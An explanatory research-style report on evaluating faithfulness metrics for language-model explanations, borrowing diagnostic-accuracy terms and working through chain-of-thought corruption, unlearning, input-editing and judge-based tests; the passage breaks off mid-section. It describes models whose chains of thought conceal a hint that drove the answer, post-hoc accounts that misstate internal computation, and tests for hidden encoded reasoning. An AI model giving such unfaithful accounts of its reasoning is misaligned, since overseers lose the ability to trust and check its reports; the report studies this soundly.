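# Measuring the faithfulness of model explanations when the reference standard is uncertain

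## Faithfulness, and the terms of diagnostic testing

A large language model can explain its answers. Faithfulness is the degree to which such an explanation reflects the reasoning that produced the model's output. Researchers have built metrics that give an explanation a faithfulness score or verdict, but these metrics can be wrong. In medicine, the standard way to measure how often a test is wrong is to run it on patients whose condition researchers have established by other means, and count the errors. The same method works for a faithfulness metric if someone can first establish which explanations are faithful.

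Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, give the example of a model that answers "No" to the question "Is Rihanna a researcher?" because it has stored the fact that she is a singer. An explanation that gives her occupation as singer is faithful. If the model instead writes that she has sold many albums, the explanation is true, and most readers would accept it, since few people who sell many albums are researchers. But the album sales played no part in the answer, because the model would have answered "No" without any record of them. Zaman and Srivastava therefore count this explanation as unfaithful, along with one that gives the wrong occupation, such as lawyer.

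The lawyer explanation is unfaithful because the model did not reason from it. It is also false, but that is a separate fault. If a model had stored that Rihanna is a lawyer and answered "No" for that reason, the same false explanation would be faithful.

### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution is the oldest of the common forms of explanation. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function that takes a model and an input and returns an importance score for each feature of the input. For a question in English, the features are words or parts of words, and a heat-map usually displays the scores. The heat-map amounts to a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the decision than others, and this claim can be false.

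A model can explain its answer in words either before or after giving it. A post-hoc explanation comes after the answer, so it cannot have influenced the answer and is at best an accurate report of how the model reached it. A chain of thought is reasoning text that comes before the answer. The model's input includes this text when it generates the answer, so the text may have contributed to it, but did not necessarily do so. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, describe a model that explained the square root of 144 with the step "144 = 12 × 12". When researchers deleted the step, the model still answered 12.

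### Faithful, plausible, correct

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that research on language models had been conflating plausibility with faithfulness, and that this is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the judge takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst possible case, because an odd-looking one would put the judge on guard.

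Correctness is a third property, which can apply to the answer or to the statements in the explanation. An explanation can be correct without being faithful, as in a case recounted by Barez and colleagues. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, adds 36 and 59, and found that it combines calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of numbers near 36 and near 60. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digits and carrying the one. That method is correct and any reader would believe the explanation, but it does not match what the tracing found. Barez and colleagues also describe a model that works out the perimeter of a right triangle. Its chain of thought gives the hypotenuse as 16, when the right value is 13, and a few lines later uses 13 without comment. The final answer is right, although following the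 written steps would give a different one.

Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if its reasoning is sound and it matches the model's decision process. That definition suits their purpose, which is to say when a reader may rely on a chain of thought, but it is less suited to testing metrics. For example, a model might pick option B because B was the right option in all the earlier examples, and say so. Its reasoning is poor, but it reports that reasoning accurately. The combined definition would class this explanation as unfaithful, so a metric that merely detected bad reasoning would get credit for detecting unfaithfulness. In this report, faithfulness therefore means only that an explanation matches the model's decision process.

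Jacovi and Goldberg draw practical rules from the same distinction. An evaluation of faithfulness should not use the correct answers to the task, because an explanation of a wrong answer can be just as faithful as an explanation of a right one. It also should not ask people to judge the quality of the explanation, because they would be judging plausibility. Even users' practical success is little evidence of faithfulness, which they illustrate with an invented system whose heat-maps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking heat-maps and would make better decisions with them, even though every heat-map would misrepresent how the model decided.

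### A matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation is far simpler than the computation it describes, so it loses information and won't match the computation for some inputs. A critic who looks long enough can therefore find a counterexample to any explanation method, and the literature Jacovi and Goldberg survey contains many. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask for graded criteria that would let researchers say a method is faithful enough for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

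Faithfulness comes in degrees, but diagnostic testing in its basic form sorts every case into one of two groups. Many diseases come in degrees too, and the usual remedy in medicine is to set a cut-off and defend it. Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015), in *STARD 2015*, the standard checklist for reporting studies of diagnostic accuracy, ask researchers to define and justify the cut-offs for both the test under study and the standard they compare it with. A study of a faithfulness metric should do the same, and it should include explanations that fall near the cut-off. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, warn that a medical study can overstate a test's accuracy if it selects severe cases and leaves out patients who are hard to diagnose. Testing a metric only on explanations that are plainly faithful or plainly invented would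 probably overstate its accuracy in the same way.

### Explanations, metrics and labels

"Evaluating faithfulness" can mean three different things. The first is scoring an explanation, which is what a metric does. The second is scoring the metric by finding out how often its results are correct. This requires a set of explanations labeled "faithful" or "unfaithful", so the third is judging the labels themselves. A good result in one of these does not imply a good result in the others.

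Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, call the scoring of metrics "meta-evaluation". They show why it is needed by applying two metrics, both meant to measure faithfulness, to several feature-attribution methods on an image classifier. The two metrics ranked the methods differently, with the Gradient method first under one and third under the other. Someone choosing a method could not tell from the scores which metric to trust.

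The disagreement is just as large for chains of thought. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, took 10,276 cases in which a hint in the prompt, meaning a cue towards one particular wrong answer, had led a model to change its answer to the hinted one. Twelve models supplied the cases. Young then applied three classifiers to the same texts, each of which was to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

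| Classifier | Share of cases counted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for fixed phrases | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a panel of three language models for the cases it missed | 82.6% |
| A single language model (Claude Sonnet 4), asked whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

Much of the gap comes from sycophancy hints, for which the panel method counted 97.3% of cases as faithful and the single model counted 53.9%. Young attributes the disagreement to two different standards, one that requires only that the text mention the hint and another that requires the text to treat the hint as a reason. The choice of classifier also changes how the models rank. Qwen3.5-27B is the most faithful of the twelve by the panel method but seventh by the single model. Young does not claim that any of the classifiers is correct, and the data could not support such a claim, because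 comparing classifiers with one another can show that they disagree but not which of them is wrong.

Going further requires labels, and the labels also need checking. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) scores metrics against FaithCoT-Bench, a published collection of 1,364 chains of thought, of which 1,304 have a human yes-or-no label. Nearly all of those 1,304 also have a code for one of four types, but the documentation did not match the released data on what the codes meant. The paper had to work out the meanings from the data, partly by checking which reading reproduced the benchmark's published accuracy figures. The error was in the documentation and gives no reason to doubt the annotations. But a researcher who relied on the documentation would have misread the codes, and careful work on the metric would not have revealed the mistake.

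### The two-by-two table

Diagnostic studies have fixed names for the parts of this comparison. The index test is the test under evaluation, here the faithfulness metric. The target condition is what the test should detect, here unfaithfulness. The reference standard supplies the labels against which researchers score the test. Bossuyt and colleagues define it as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present, and reserve the term "gold standard" for an error-free one.

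In diagnostic testing, a positive case is one that has the condition. Here the condition is unfaithfulness, so an unfaithful explanation is a positive case. Most metrics give higher scores to more faithful explanations, so a low score is a positive result. This choice follows medical usage and fits the likely purpose of a metric, which is to catch explanations that would mislead someone.

Take twenty explanations, of which the reference standard labels five unfaithful and fifteen faithful. A metric examines all twenty and flags six as unfaithful.

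| | Labelled unfaithful | Labelled faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric flags | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Metric passes | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 5 | 15 | 20 |

Sensitivity is the share of unfaithful explanations that the metric flags (3 of 5, or 60%). Specificity is the share of faithful explanations that it passes (12 of 15, or 80%). Prevalence is the share of all explanations that are unfaithful (5 of 20, or 25%). If "faithful" were the positive case instead, sensitivity would be 80% and specificity 60%, so readers can't interpret a reported sensitivity without knowing which case is positive.

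Both sensitivity and specificity are needed because overall agreement may not distinguish a useful metric from a useless one. The metric agrees with the labels on 15 of the 20 explanations, or 75%. A useless metric that passed every explanation would also agree on 15, but its sensitivity would be zero and its specificity 100%.

Both figures can change from one study to another. Bossuyt and colleagues stress that the sensitivity and specificity of a medical test vary with the patients and the setting, and that estimates also differ when studies define the reference standard differently. The sensitivity estimate here is also imprecise because it rests on only five unfaithful explanations, so changing the verdict on one of them moves it by 20 percentage points.

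### Other uses of "sensitivity"

In research on explainability the word usually means something else, namely how strongly an output responds to a change. Yeh and colleagues define the max-sensitivity of an explanation as the largest change in it when the input moves by no more than a small distance *r*:

max ‖Φ(f, y) − Φ(f, x)‖, over all inputs y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Here f is the model, x the original input and Φ the explanation. Low values are desirable in this case, but only up to a point, because an explanation that never changed would get a perfect score of zero and explain nothing. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) lists variants that alter the model instead of the input.

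Sensitivity is also the name of an axiom from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The first part of the axiom, as stated in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), is that if an input differs from a baseline in exactly one feature and the model's predictions for the two differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Zaman and Srivastava use "metric sensitivity" for the way a metric's scores shift with the details of its procedure, and Young's "classifier sensitivity" is close to that. Readers of these works and the diagnostic literature will find high sensitivity praised in some places and criticised in others. Below, sensitivity always means the share of unfaithful explanations that the metric flags.

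### Why the reference standard is the hard part

Some diseases can be diagnosed with certainty only by autopsy, but no comparable test exists for a model's reasoning. Researchers can copy every number inside an open model and still be unable to say, in words they could compare with an explanation, why it answered "No". The Rihanna example is clear only because the reason is stipulated. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds is a real finding, but it depends on the tracing method having identified the right steps.

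Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Hedström and colleagues reach a similar view about feature attribution. Researchers sometimes build artificial datasets in which they know which features determine the right answer, and use those features as labels. But a model may reach the right answer using other features, so even these labels may misdescribe it, and only perfect knowledge of the model would give true ones. They therefore argue that without true labels nobody can establish a metric's validity, which is whether it measures what it should. Researchers can still usefully study its reliability, which is whether it gives similar results under similar conditions, but a perfectly reliable metric can still be wrong.

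Every label rests on an assumption about how the model reasons. Researchers who change a fact in a model and label explanations to match assume that the model now reasons from the changed fact. Those who plant a hint and see the answer move to the hinted option assume that the hint caused the move. Human annotators have to assume that the text shows the model's reasoning. Each assumption is reasonable in many cases but false in some, and the table does not show which labels rest on a false one.

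A single wrong reference label can change a metric's measured sensitivity and specificity, even when the metric's verdicts stay the same. Suppose that one of the three explanations that were labeled faithful but flagged by the metric was really unfaithful. With the label corrected, the metric has caught 4 of 6 unfaithful explanations and passed 12 of 14 faithful ones. Its sensitivity rises from 60% to 67% and its specificity from 80% to 86%.

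## How faithfulness metrics compute their scores

Nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning, so most faithfulness metrics rely on experiments. Researchers change the explanation, the question or the model itself and record whether and how the answer changes. Other metrics give the unchanged explanation to a reader, usually another model. Both kinds of metric measure behavior, such as whether the answer stayed the same. Inferring faithfulness from that behavior requires an assumption, and the inference can be wrong wherever the assumption fails.

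### Corrupting the chain of thought

Suppose pens cost 3 dollars each, orders over 10 dollars get 2 dollars off, and a model has to choose whether five pens cost (A) 13 dollars or (B) 15 dollars. It writes "Five pens cost 15 dollars. That is over 10 dollars, so the discount applies. 15 − 2 = 13", and answers A. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced four ways of tampering with such a chain of thought before asking for the answer. Later researchers use them to judge single explanations, as follows:

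| Test | Change to the chain of thought | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Keep only the beginning | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace all of it with dots | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Make one step wrong and let the model continue from there | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword it | The answer stays the same |

Early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes all assume that a model that used its written steps will answer differently when those steps are missing or wrong. If the model gives the same answer without the steps, it may have reached that answer first and written the steps to fit.

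In the early answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought before its first sentence and then after each sentence, and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain. They summarize the results as the area over the curve of matching answers, so a higher figure means the answer depended on more of the chain. For a 175-billion-parameter model, the area was 0.44 on a set of algebra problems and 0.02 on easy school science questions.

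A second model added a mistake by rewriting one sentence of the chain of thought, and the original model continued from there. In one example, the original chain multiplied 30% by 24% to get 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%. The second model produced a plausible mistake at least 80% of the time. When it fails to, an unchanged answer is not evidence that the chain is unfaithful.

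The paraphrasing test is interpreted in the opposite way because a paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning. A model that reasons from the stated meaning should give the same answer after a rewording, so a changed answer suggests that something other than the meaning mattered. Lanham and colleagues were looking for information that people could not read, hidden in word choice or punctuation. They did not show the paraphrasing model the question, so that it would not steer the text towards the right answer. Most chains state the answer at the end, where a reworded answer would have decided the result. The paraphrasing model therefore reworded only the opening of each chain, and the original model wrote the rest.

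Lanham and colleagues used filler tokens and paraphrasing to compare accuracy over whole tasks, not to judge individual chains. They wanted to test whether chains of thought help merely by giving the model more computation, or by carrying a hidden code. Filler tokens (dots) did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased chains did about as well as the originals. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) shows the later, binary use of filler tokens, in which a chain scores 1 if replacing it with "..." changes the answer and 0 if it does not.

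Zaman and Srivastava turn all four tests into continuous scores. Let *z* be the probability of the model's original answer before the corruption and *z′* the probability of the same answer afterwards. Then

score = z − z′ for early answering, filler tokens and adding mistakes

score = 1 − (z − z′) for paraphrasing

If replacing the chain with dots lowers the probability of A from 0.90 to 0.60, A is still the model's answer, so the binary test flags the chain. The continuous score is 0.30, showing that the chain had some influence. Zaman and Srivastava keep the sign of the difference so that a rise in probability does not count in the explanation's favor. In one of their examples, dots raised the probability of the answer from 0.85 to 0.95, so the score is about −0.1. Without the sign, it would be 0.1, the same as if the dots had lowered the probability by that amount.

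Another of their examples shows that a paraphrase can lower the score by changing the content of a chain of thought. A model gave a probability of 0.59 to the answer that P. G. Wodehouse's favorite book was *The Hunger Games*, although its chain of thought included the fact that he died before the book came out. The paraphrase added a sentence with the opposite conclusion, "The best answer is: No", and the probability fell to 0.36. The formula gives a score of 0.77, which counts the fall of 0.23 against the chain. But the fall is not evidence of a hidden code, because the paraphrase changed the content as well as the wording.

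The pen problem also shows how these tests can flag a faithful explanation as unfaithful. Suppose the model multiplies, checks the discount and subtracts, and its chain accurately describes those steps. When the chain is replaced by dots, the model can still carry out the same three operations internally and answer A. The test flags the chain because the answer hasn't changed. This error is more likely with capable models. Lanham and colleagues found that on seven of eight tasks, writing a chain changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than it changed the 175-billion-parameter model's. They conclude that the larger model's reasoning is less faithful, and suggest this is partly because it can often answer confidently without the chain. But a model that doesn't need its chain may still describe its reasoning accurately in it, and they acknowledge that reasoning written after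 the conclusion is settled can be faithful.

Now suppose that B was the right answer in all the earlier examples in the prompt. This biases the model towards B, and it writes that the discount applies only to orders of more than ten pens, so the price is 15 dollars. If we replace this text with dots, the model no longer has an argument for B and answers A. The chain of thought passes the test because it influenced the answer, even though it doesn't mention the pattern that led the model to misread the rule.

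### Deleting and unlearning steps

Early answering always removes the end of a chain. Step removal deletes one step at a time and leaves the others in place, which gives a finer reading. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* examines a metric of this type, called soft_faithfulness, that comes with FaithCoT-Bench. For a chain with T steps and an answer *a*, it is the mean absolute change in the answer's probability:

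soft_faithfulness = (1/T) × Σ |P(a given the full chain) − P(a given the chain without step i)|, summed over i = 1 to T

Suppose the model in the pen problem gives answer A a probability of 0.90 after its full three-step chain.

| Deleted step | Probability of A | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|
| "Five pens cost 15 dollars." | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| "That is over 10 dollars, so the discount applies." | 0.95 | 0.05 |
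| "15 − 2 = 13" | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The changes add up to 0.60, so the score is 0.60 / 3 = 0.20. Deleting the sentence about the discount made the answer more likely, but the formula still counts this as dependence on that step. With signed differences, which Zaman and Srivastava prefer for their own scores, the score would be 0.50 / 3, or about 0.17.

Prefix instability, a related measure in *Two Regimes*, adds the chain's steps one at a time instead of removing them. At each step from the second onward, it sums the absolute changes in the probabilities of all the options, then averages these sums. If A has a probability of 0.40 after the first sentence, 0.45 after the second and 0.90 after the third, with the rest going to B, the sums are 0.10 and 0.90 and the instability is 0.50.

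Both measures assume that if the model reasoned through the written steps, its answer depends on them. This assumption fails when the model can solve the problem again without the deleted step. It works out the missing 15 dollars from the question, so the probability of A hardly changes and a faithful chain gets a low score. *Two Regimes* gives this as a likely reason that correct chains scored low even though human annotators had judged them faithful. Repetition has a similar effect, because when a chain makes the same point twice, the model can still read it after either sentence is deleted.

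An invented justification can score well if every sentence supports the answer. Suppose a model guesses which song is the odd one out and then writes, "It is the only slow one. It is the only sad one. It is the only one in a minor key." As the metric deletes these sentences, the model may become less sure of its choice with each deletion because it can't rely on its original guess. The explanation then gets a high score, although none of the three reasons led to the choice.

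Deleting a reasoning step from the text doesn't remove the related knowledge from the model's parameters. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that all tests that edit the written reasoning therefore measure whether the answer is consistent with that reasoning, which they call contextual faithfulness. To test whether the written reasoning matches the knowledge stored in the parameters, they change the parameters.

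The model first answers the question directly and also writes a chain of thought. Tutek and colleagues split the chain into sentences and, for each one, train a separate copy of the model to unlearn it, which means making that sentence less probable. They adjust only one set of weights in each layer, which earlier work had identified as a store of facts. Each copy then answers the original question without writing a chain. The whole chain counts as faithful under the hard version of the score if any copy's answer differs from the original. The soft version scores each sentence by how much unlearning it lowers the probability of the original answer.

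This requires checks on the unlearning itself. Efficacy is the proportional fall in the probability of the target sentence, so a fall from 0.50 to 0.30 is an efficacy of 40%. To check whether the training did wider damage, Tutek and colleagues also ask each altered model 20 other questions from the same dataset and report the share of unchanged answers, which they call specificity (unrelated to the specificity of a diagnostic test). For Llama-3-8B, efficacy ranged from 21% to 48% over four datasets, while specificity was at least 95%. The researchers do not aim for 100% efficacy, because a model that could no longer produce the target sentence at all would probably lose its fluency as well.

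A changed answer is stronger evidence than an unchanged one. Tutek and colleagues list three possible reasons for an unchanged answer: the unlearning failed to remove the real reasoning, the model had another valid route to the same answer, or the chain was unfaithful. They therefore treat the share of chains that pass as a lower bound on the share that are faithful. Anyone who uses the test to flag unfaithful explanations will also flag faithful ones when the model had a second route.

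The test can also pass an unfaithful explanation. In the Rihanna example, training the model to forget the album sales might weaken its knowledge of a closely related fact, that she is a singer, which was the real reason for its "No". The answer could then change, and the explanation would pass. Checking the model on twenty random questions from the same dataset might well miss this damage, since few if any would concern Rihanna. The test also assumes that a model uses the same reasoning when it answers directly as when it writes out its steps first.

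### Changing the question

Another group of tests edits the input rather than the explanation. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert words into the input and look for cases where the model's answer changes. In those cases, the inserted words must have influenced the new answer, so the test flags the new explanation if it doesn't mention them. If the answer stays the same, the insertion provides no evidence about whether the explanation is faithful.

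The inserted words can be chosen by a helper model trained to find insertions that change the answer, or at random. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the random approach. A language model places an adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb, and the test tries 20 insertions for each input. Atanasova and colleagues found an insertion that led to an unfaithful explanation for up to 46% of inputs with the helper model, and for up to 59% when they added random insertions. Because a more thorough search finds more failures in the same model, rates from studies with different search methods are not comparable. Atanasova and colleagues also describe a reverse test, which builds a new input from the reasons in an explanation and checks whether the model still gives its original answer.

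Checking only whether the answer changed loses information about how much an inserted word affected the model. A word that lowers an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.55 may leave the answer unchanged, in which case the test doesn't count it. A word that lowers the probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can change the answer, and the explanation must then mention the word to pass. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel et al., 2024) gives theoretical reasons for preferring a continuous version of the test, according to Zaman and Srivastava. A score based on probabilities can give more weight to whether an explanation mentions a word when that word had a larger effect.

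Searching the explanation for the inserted word is also a crude check. Suppose a model's answer changes from "dangerous" to "harmless" when "A man points a gun" becomes "A man points a plastic gun". The explanation "The gun cannot fire" reports what the model inferred from "plastic", but the test flags it as unfaithful because it omits the word. The explanation "A man points a plastic gun, and he is smiling, so he means no harm" passes because it includes the word, even though the smile is invented and the stated reason played no part in the answer.

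In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) check both the answer and the chain of thought. They edit medical questions, such as by changing "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", and have the model solve the edited question from the start. An unchanged answer alone does not show that the model ignored the edit, since two clinicians found the original answer still defensible for 98.5% of the 197 edited questions they reviewed. Xu and colleagues therefore count cases where the answer stays the same and the chain does not mention the new word. This happened after 72.9% of the relevant edits, across a panel of models. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness when given the edited question. The measure assumes that a model that considered the edit would either mention it or change its answer, so it also counts a model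 that noticed the new word, rightly thought it irrelevant and left it out.

### Comparing input contributions

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) proposed CC-SHAP in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. The metric builds on SHAP, a feature-attribution method that observes how a model's output changes when parts of the input are missing. As Zaman and Srivastava describe it, CC-SHAP computes two sets of importance scores. One measures how much each input token (a word or part of a word) contributed to the answer, and the other measures how much it contributed to the explanation, combined across the explanation's tokens. CC-SHAP then scores how closely the two sets agree. It doesn't require the model's answer to change, and it works for both chains of thought and post-hoc explanations.

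CC-SHAP assumes that a faithful explanation draws on the same parts of the input as the answer did. But an explanation can require words that had no bearing on the answer. If "not" settles the answer to a long question about a named patient, a faithful explanation may still use the patient's name, age and symptoms to describe the case, which would lower its score. A high score can also mislead. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, both the answer and the explanation about carrying the one presumably depend on the same two numbers. CC-SHAP could then give the explanation a high score, because it compares only which inputs matter, not what the model does with them.

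### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

For feature attributions, the standard tests act on the input words that the explanation ranks highest, known as the rationale. Sufficiency asks whether the rationale alone is enough to support the answer, and comprehensiveness asks how far the answer's probability falls without it. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, define them as

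sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full input) − p(rationale only))

comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full input) − p(input without the rationale))

where p is the probability of the answer that the model gave for the full input. Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive with a probability of 0.95, and the rationale is the word "loved". If "loved" on its own gives 0.90, sufficiency is 0.95. If the review without "loved" gives 0.60, comprehensiveness is 0.35. High values of both count as evidence that the explanation is faithful.

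A model may lean towards "positive" even with no input, so researchers usually adjust for a blank baseline. If the model outputs 0.50 for a blank input, that input's sufficiency is 0.55. The normalized sufficiency is then (0.95 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.89, and the normalized comprehensiveness is 0.35 / (1 − 0.55) = 0.78. Since both scores depend on how many words the rationale includes, Zhao and Aletras calculate them for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and combine the results.

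Both measures assume that the model treats a shortened input the same way as the full one. If the review also contains "wonderful", a model that relied on "loved" might use "wonderful" instead when "loved" is removed. Comprehensiveness would then be near zero for a faithful heat-map. An unfaithful heat-map might highlight "the", "was" and "it", which did not affect the prediction. Removing these words leaves a broken sentence, so the model's confidence drops and comprehensiveness rises.

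### Text unlike anything the model normally reads

This last error is an example of a more general problem. Models learn from ordinary text, and a sentence with missing words or a page of dots is unlike almost anything in their training data. The probability may therefore fall because the text is odd rather than because it has lost information. Zhao and Aletras add that a model is unlikely to process a corrupted input by the same reasoning as the original, so its output on the corrupted input may be poor evidence of how it reached the original answer.

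Zaman and Srivastava give an example from early answering. The prompt stated that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling and asked whether he plays baseball. The chain of thought was "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball", and the answer "No" had a probability of 0.96. When they kept only the first third of the characters, "Satchel Paige profess", the probability fell to 0.05. The model still had the information it needed, because the statement about hurling was in the prompt. The broken-off word probably accounts for much of the fall.

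The direction of the error depends on the test. Some tests, such as the filler-token test, count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, so confusing text can make an unfaithful explanation pass. The paraphrasing test counts a changed answer as a sign of unfaithfulness, so an awkward rewording can make it flag a faithful explanation. A model may also ignore garbled text and answer from the question alone. If its answer then stays the same, the filler-token test would flag a reasoning chain that the model had used.

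Researchers have tried several ways of making corrupted text more like what the model saw in training. Zaman and Srivastava found that, on three of their four tasks, replacing the whole chain with a single "..." worked better than replacing every character with three dots. Cutting chains at natural breaks made two models' results on early answering more alike on three tasks, but less alike on the fourth. Zhao and Aletras randomly set to zero some of the numbers that represent each word in the model, in proportion to the word's importance score, rather than deleting whole words. This also lets the test distinguish between two heat-maps that highlight the same words with different weights. But the model never saw partly erased words in training, unless the training included similar noise.

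*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) includes a measure that leaves the text intact. It calculates how strongly the model's prediction of its answer would respond to a tiny change in each token, then reports the chain of thought's share of the total response. A higher share means that the answer depends more on the chain relative to the prompt. A second measure blocks the model's access to the chain while it produces the answer. The first measure ranked two models in the same order as a check on whether they acknowledged hints, while the blocking measure ranked them in the opposite order. However, agreement on the order of two models is weak evidence, and tiny changes may not show what would happen if a whole step were missing.

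### Asking a reader

Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model's answer. The reader, called the simulator, is often a smaller model. In the form that Zaman and Srivastava use, the score is

(1 if the simulator predicts the answer with the explanation, otherwise 0) − (1 if it predicts the answer without the explanation, otherwise 0)

A score of 1 means that the simulator predicted the answer correctly only with the explanation, 0 that the explanation didn't change whether the prediction was correct, and −1 that the explanation turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. This scoring relies on the assumption that an explanation which helps the simulator does so by conveying the model's reasoning. The simulator can often predict the answer to an easy question without help, in which case even a perfectly faithful explanation scores 0. By contrast, the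 unfaithful album explanation for Rihanna could score 1 if the simulator had no information about her and guessed "Yes" until it was given the album sales.

A hint-mention check, such as the three that Young compared, tests whether the chain of thought acknowledges a hint that changed the model's answer when added to the prompt. Jia and colleagues had four language models judge whether each chain explicitly acknowledged the hint's influence on the answer. Qwen3-8B's chains did so in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's in 54.3%.

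The check assumes that the hint caused the answer to change and that a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint, though researchers dispute whether leaving a hint out shows unfaithfulness. Even if it does, the check can flag a faithful chain, because many models choose their words partly at random and an answer can change between two runs for reasons unrelated to the hint. A chain that accurately leaves the hint out would then look like concealment. The check can also miss an unfaithful chain. One that reads "I worked this out myself, and it agrees with the professor's suggestion of B" mentions the hint and could pass a lenient check, even if the model had worked out nothing and followed the suggestion.

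Finally, researchers can give a language model the question and the chain of thought and ask it how faithful the chain is. *Two Regimes* does this with GPT-4o-mini and a single prompt, fixed before any results were seen. The judge sees the question, the options and the chain but not the correct answer, and returns an unfaithfulness score from 0 to 100. Unlike with most other metrics, a higher score means the judge rated the chain as less faithful.

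A judge that reads only the text has to assume that unfaithful reasoning leaves visible traces, such as a gap in the argument or a conclusion that doesn't follow. It may therefore flag a faithful explanation for its poor reasoning, as with the model that admits to picking B because B was right in the earlier examples. It may also miss an unfaithful explanation that reads coherently. *Two Regimes* reports that Llama-3.1-8B answered E to an algebra problem, but when the prompt contained a hint towards B, it wrote a coherent derivation of B that never mentioned the hint. If the hint was the real reason for the new answer, a judge couldn't detect that from the derivation alone.

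## Accuracy measures for a faithfulness metric

We assume for now that every label is right. Most metrics produce a score, so someone has to choose a threshold below which an explanation counts as unfaithful. Some accuracy measures describe a metric at one threshold. Others use no particular threshold and describe only how well the metric ranks explanations, but a metric can rank well even if no threshold works.

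### Turning a score into a verdict

The earlier example had twenty explanations. Suppose a metric gives them these scores, where a higher score means more faithful:

- Unfaithful: 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.55, 0.75
- Faithful: 0.25, 0.35, 0.48, 0.52, 0.61, 0.64, 0.66, 0.70, 0.72, 0.78, 0.82, 0.85, 0.88, 0.92, 0.95

Flagging every score below 0.5 gives the same results as before. Other thresholds give other results:

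| Flag scores below | Unfaithful flagged | Faithful flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 20% | 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 15 | 60% | 80% | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 15 | 80% | 73% | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 5 of 5 | 10 of 15 | 100% | 33% | 0.33 |

Raising the threshold can only add flags, so sensitivity rises or stays the same, while specificity falls or stays the same. A binary metric, such as the filler-token test in its original form, has a single sensitivity and a single specificity, so its users can't trade one for the other.

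Youden's index combines the two figures:

Youden's index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Youden's index equals the share of unfaithful explanations that the metric flags minus the share of faithful ones it flags. A metric that flagged 30% of explanations at random would flag about 30% of each group, so its index would be about 0. A perfect metric has an index of 1, and a negative index means the metric flags a larger share of faithful explanations than of unfaithful ones.

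In the example, the index is highest for thresholds between 0.55 and 0.61. That makes 0.6 a reasonable choice only if a percentage point of sensitivity is worth as much as a percentage point of specificity. Someone who acts on passed explanations without reading them would probably value sensitivity more, while someone who has to check every flag by hand might prefer fewer false alarms.

Xu and colleagues use the same arithmetic to score models on medical questions. They measure how often a model's answer changes after clinically relevant edits and how often it stays the same after edits that should not matter, then average the two rates. The average is 0.5 for a model whose answers change equally often after both kinds of edit. If we treat the first rate as sensitivity and the second as specificity, the average equals (Youden's index + 1) / 2.

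### How much a flag tells the user

Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the label, but a user has the metric's result and wants to know whether it is right. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged explanations that are unfaithful. The negative predictive value is the share of passed explanations that are faithful. At a threshold of 0.5, the metric in the example flags six explanations, three of them unfaithful, so the positive predictive value is 50%. It passes fourteen, twelve of them faithful, so the negative predictive value is 86%.

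Both values depend heavily on prevalence. Take 1,000 explanations, of which 100 are unfaithful, and a metric with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8. It flags 80 of the 100 unfaithful explanations, but it also flags 180 of the 900 faithful ones. Only 80 of the 260 flags are right, or about 31%. The same metric gives very different results at other prevalences:

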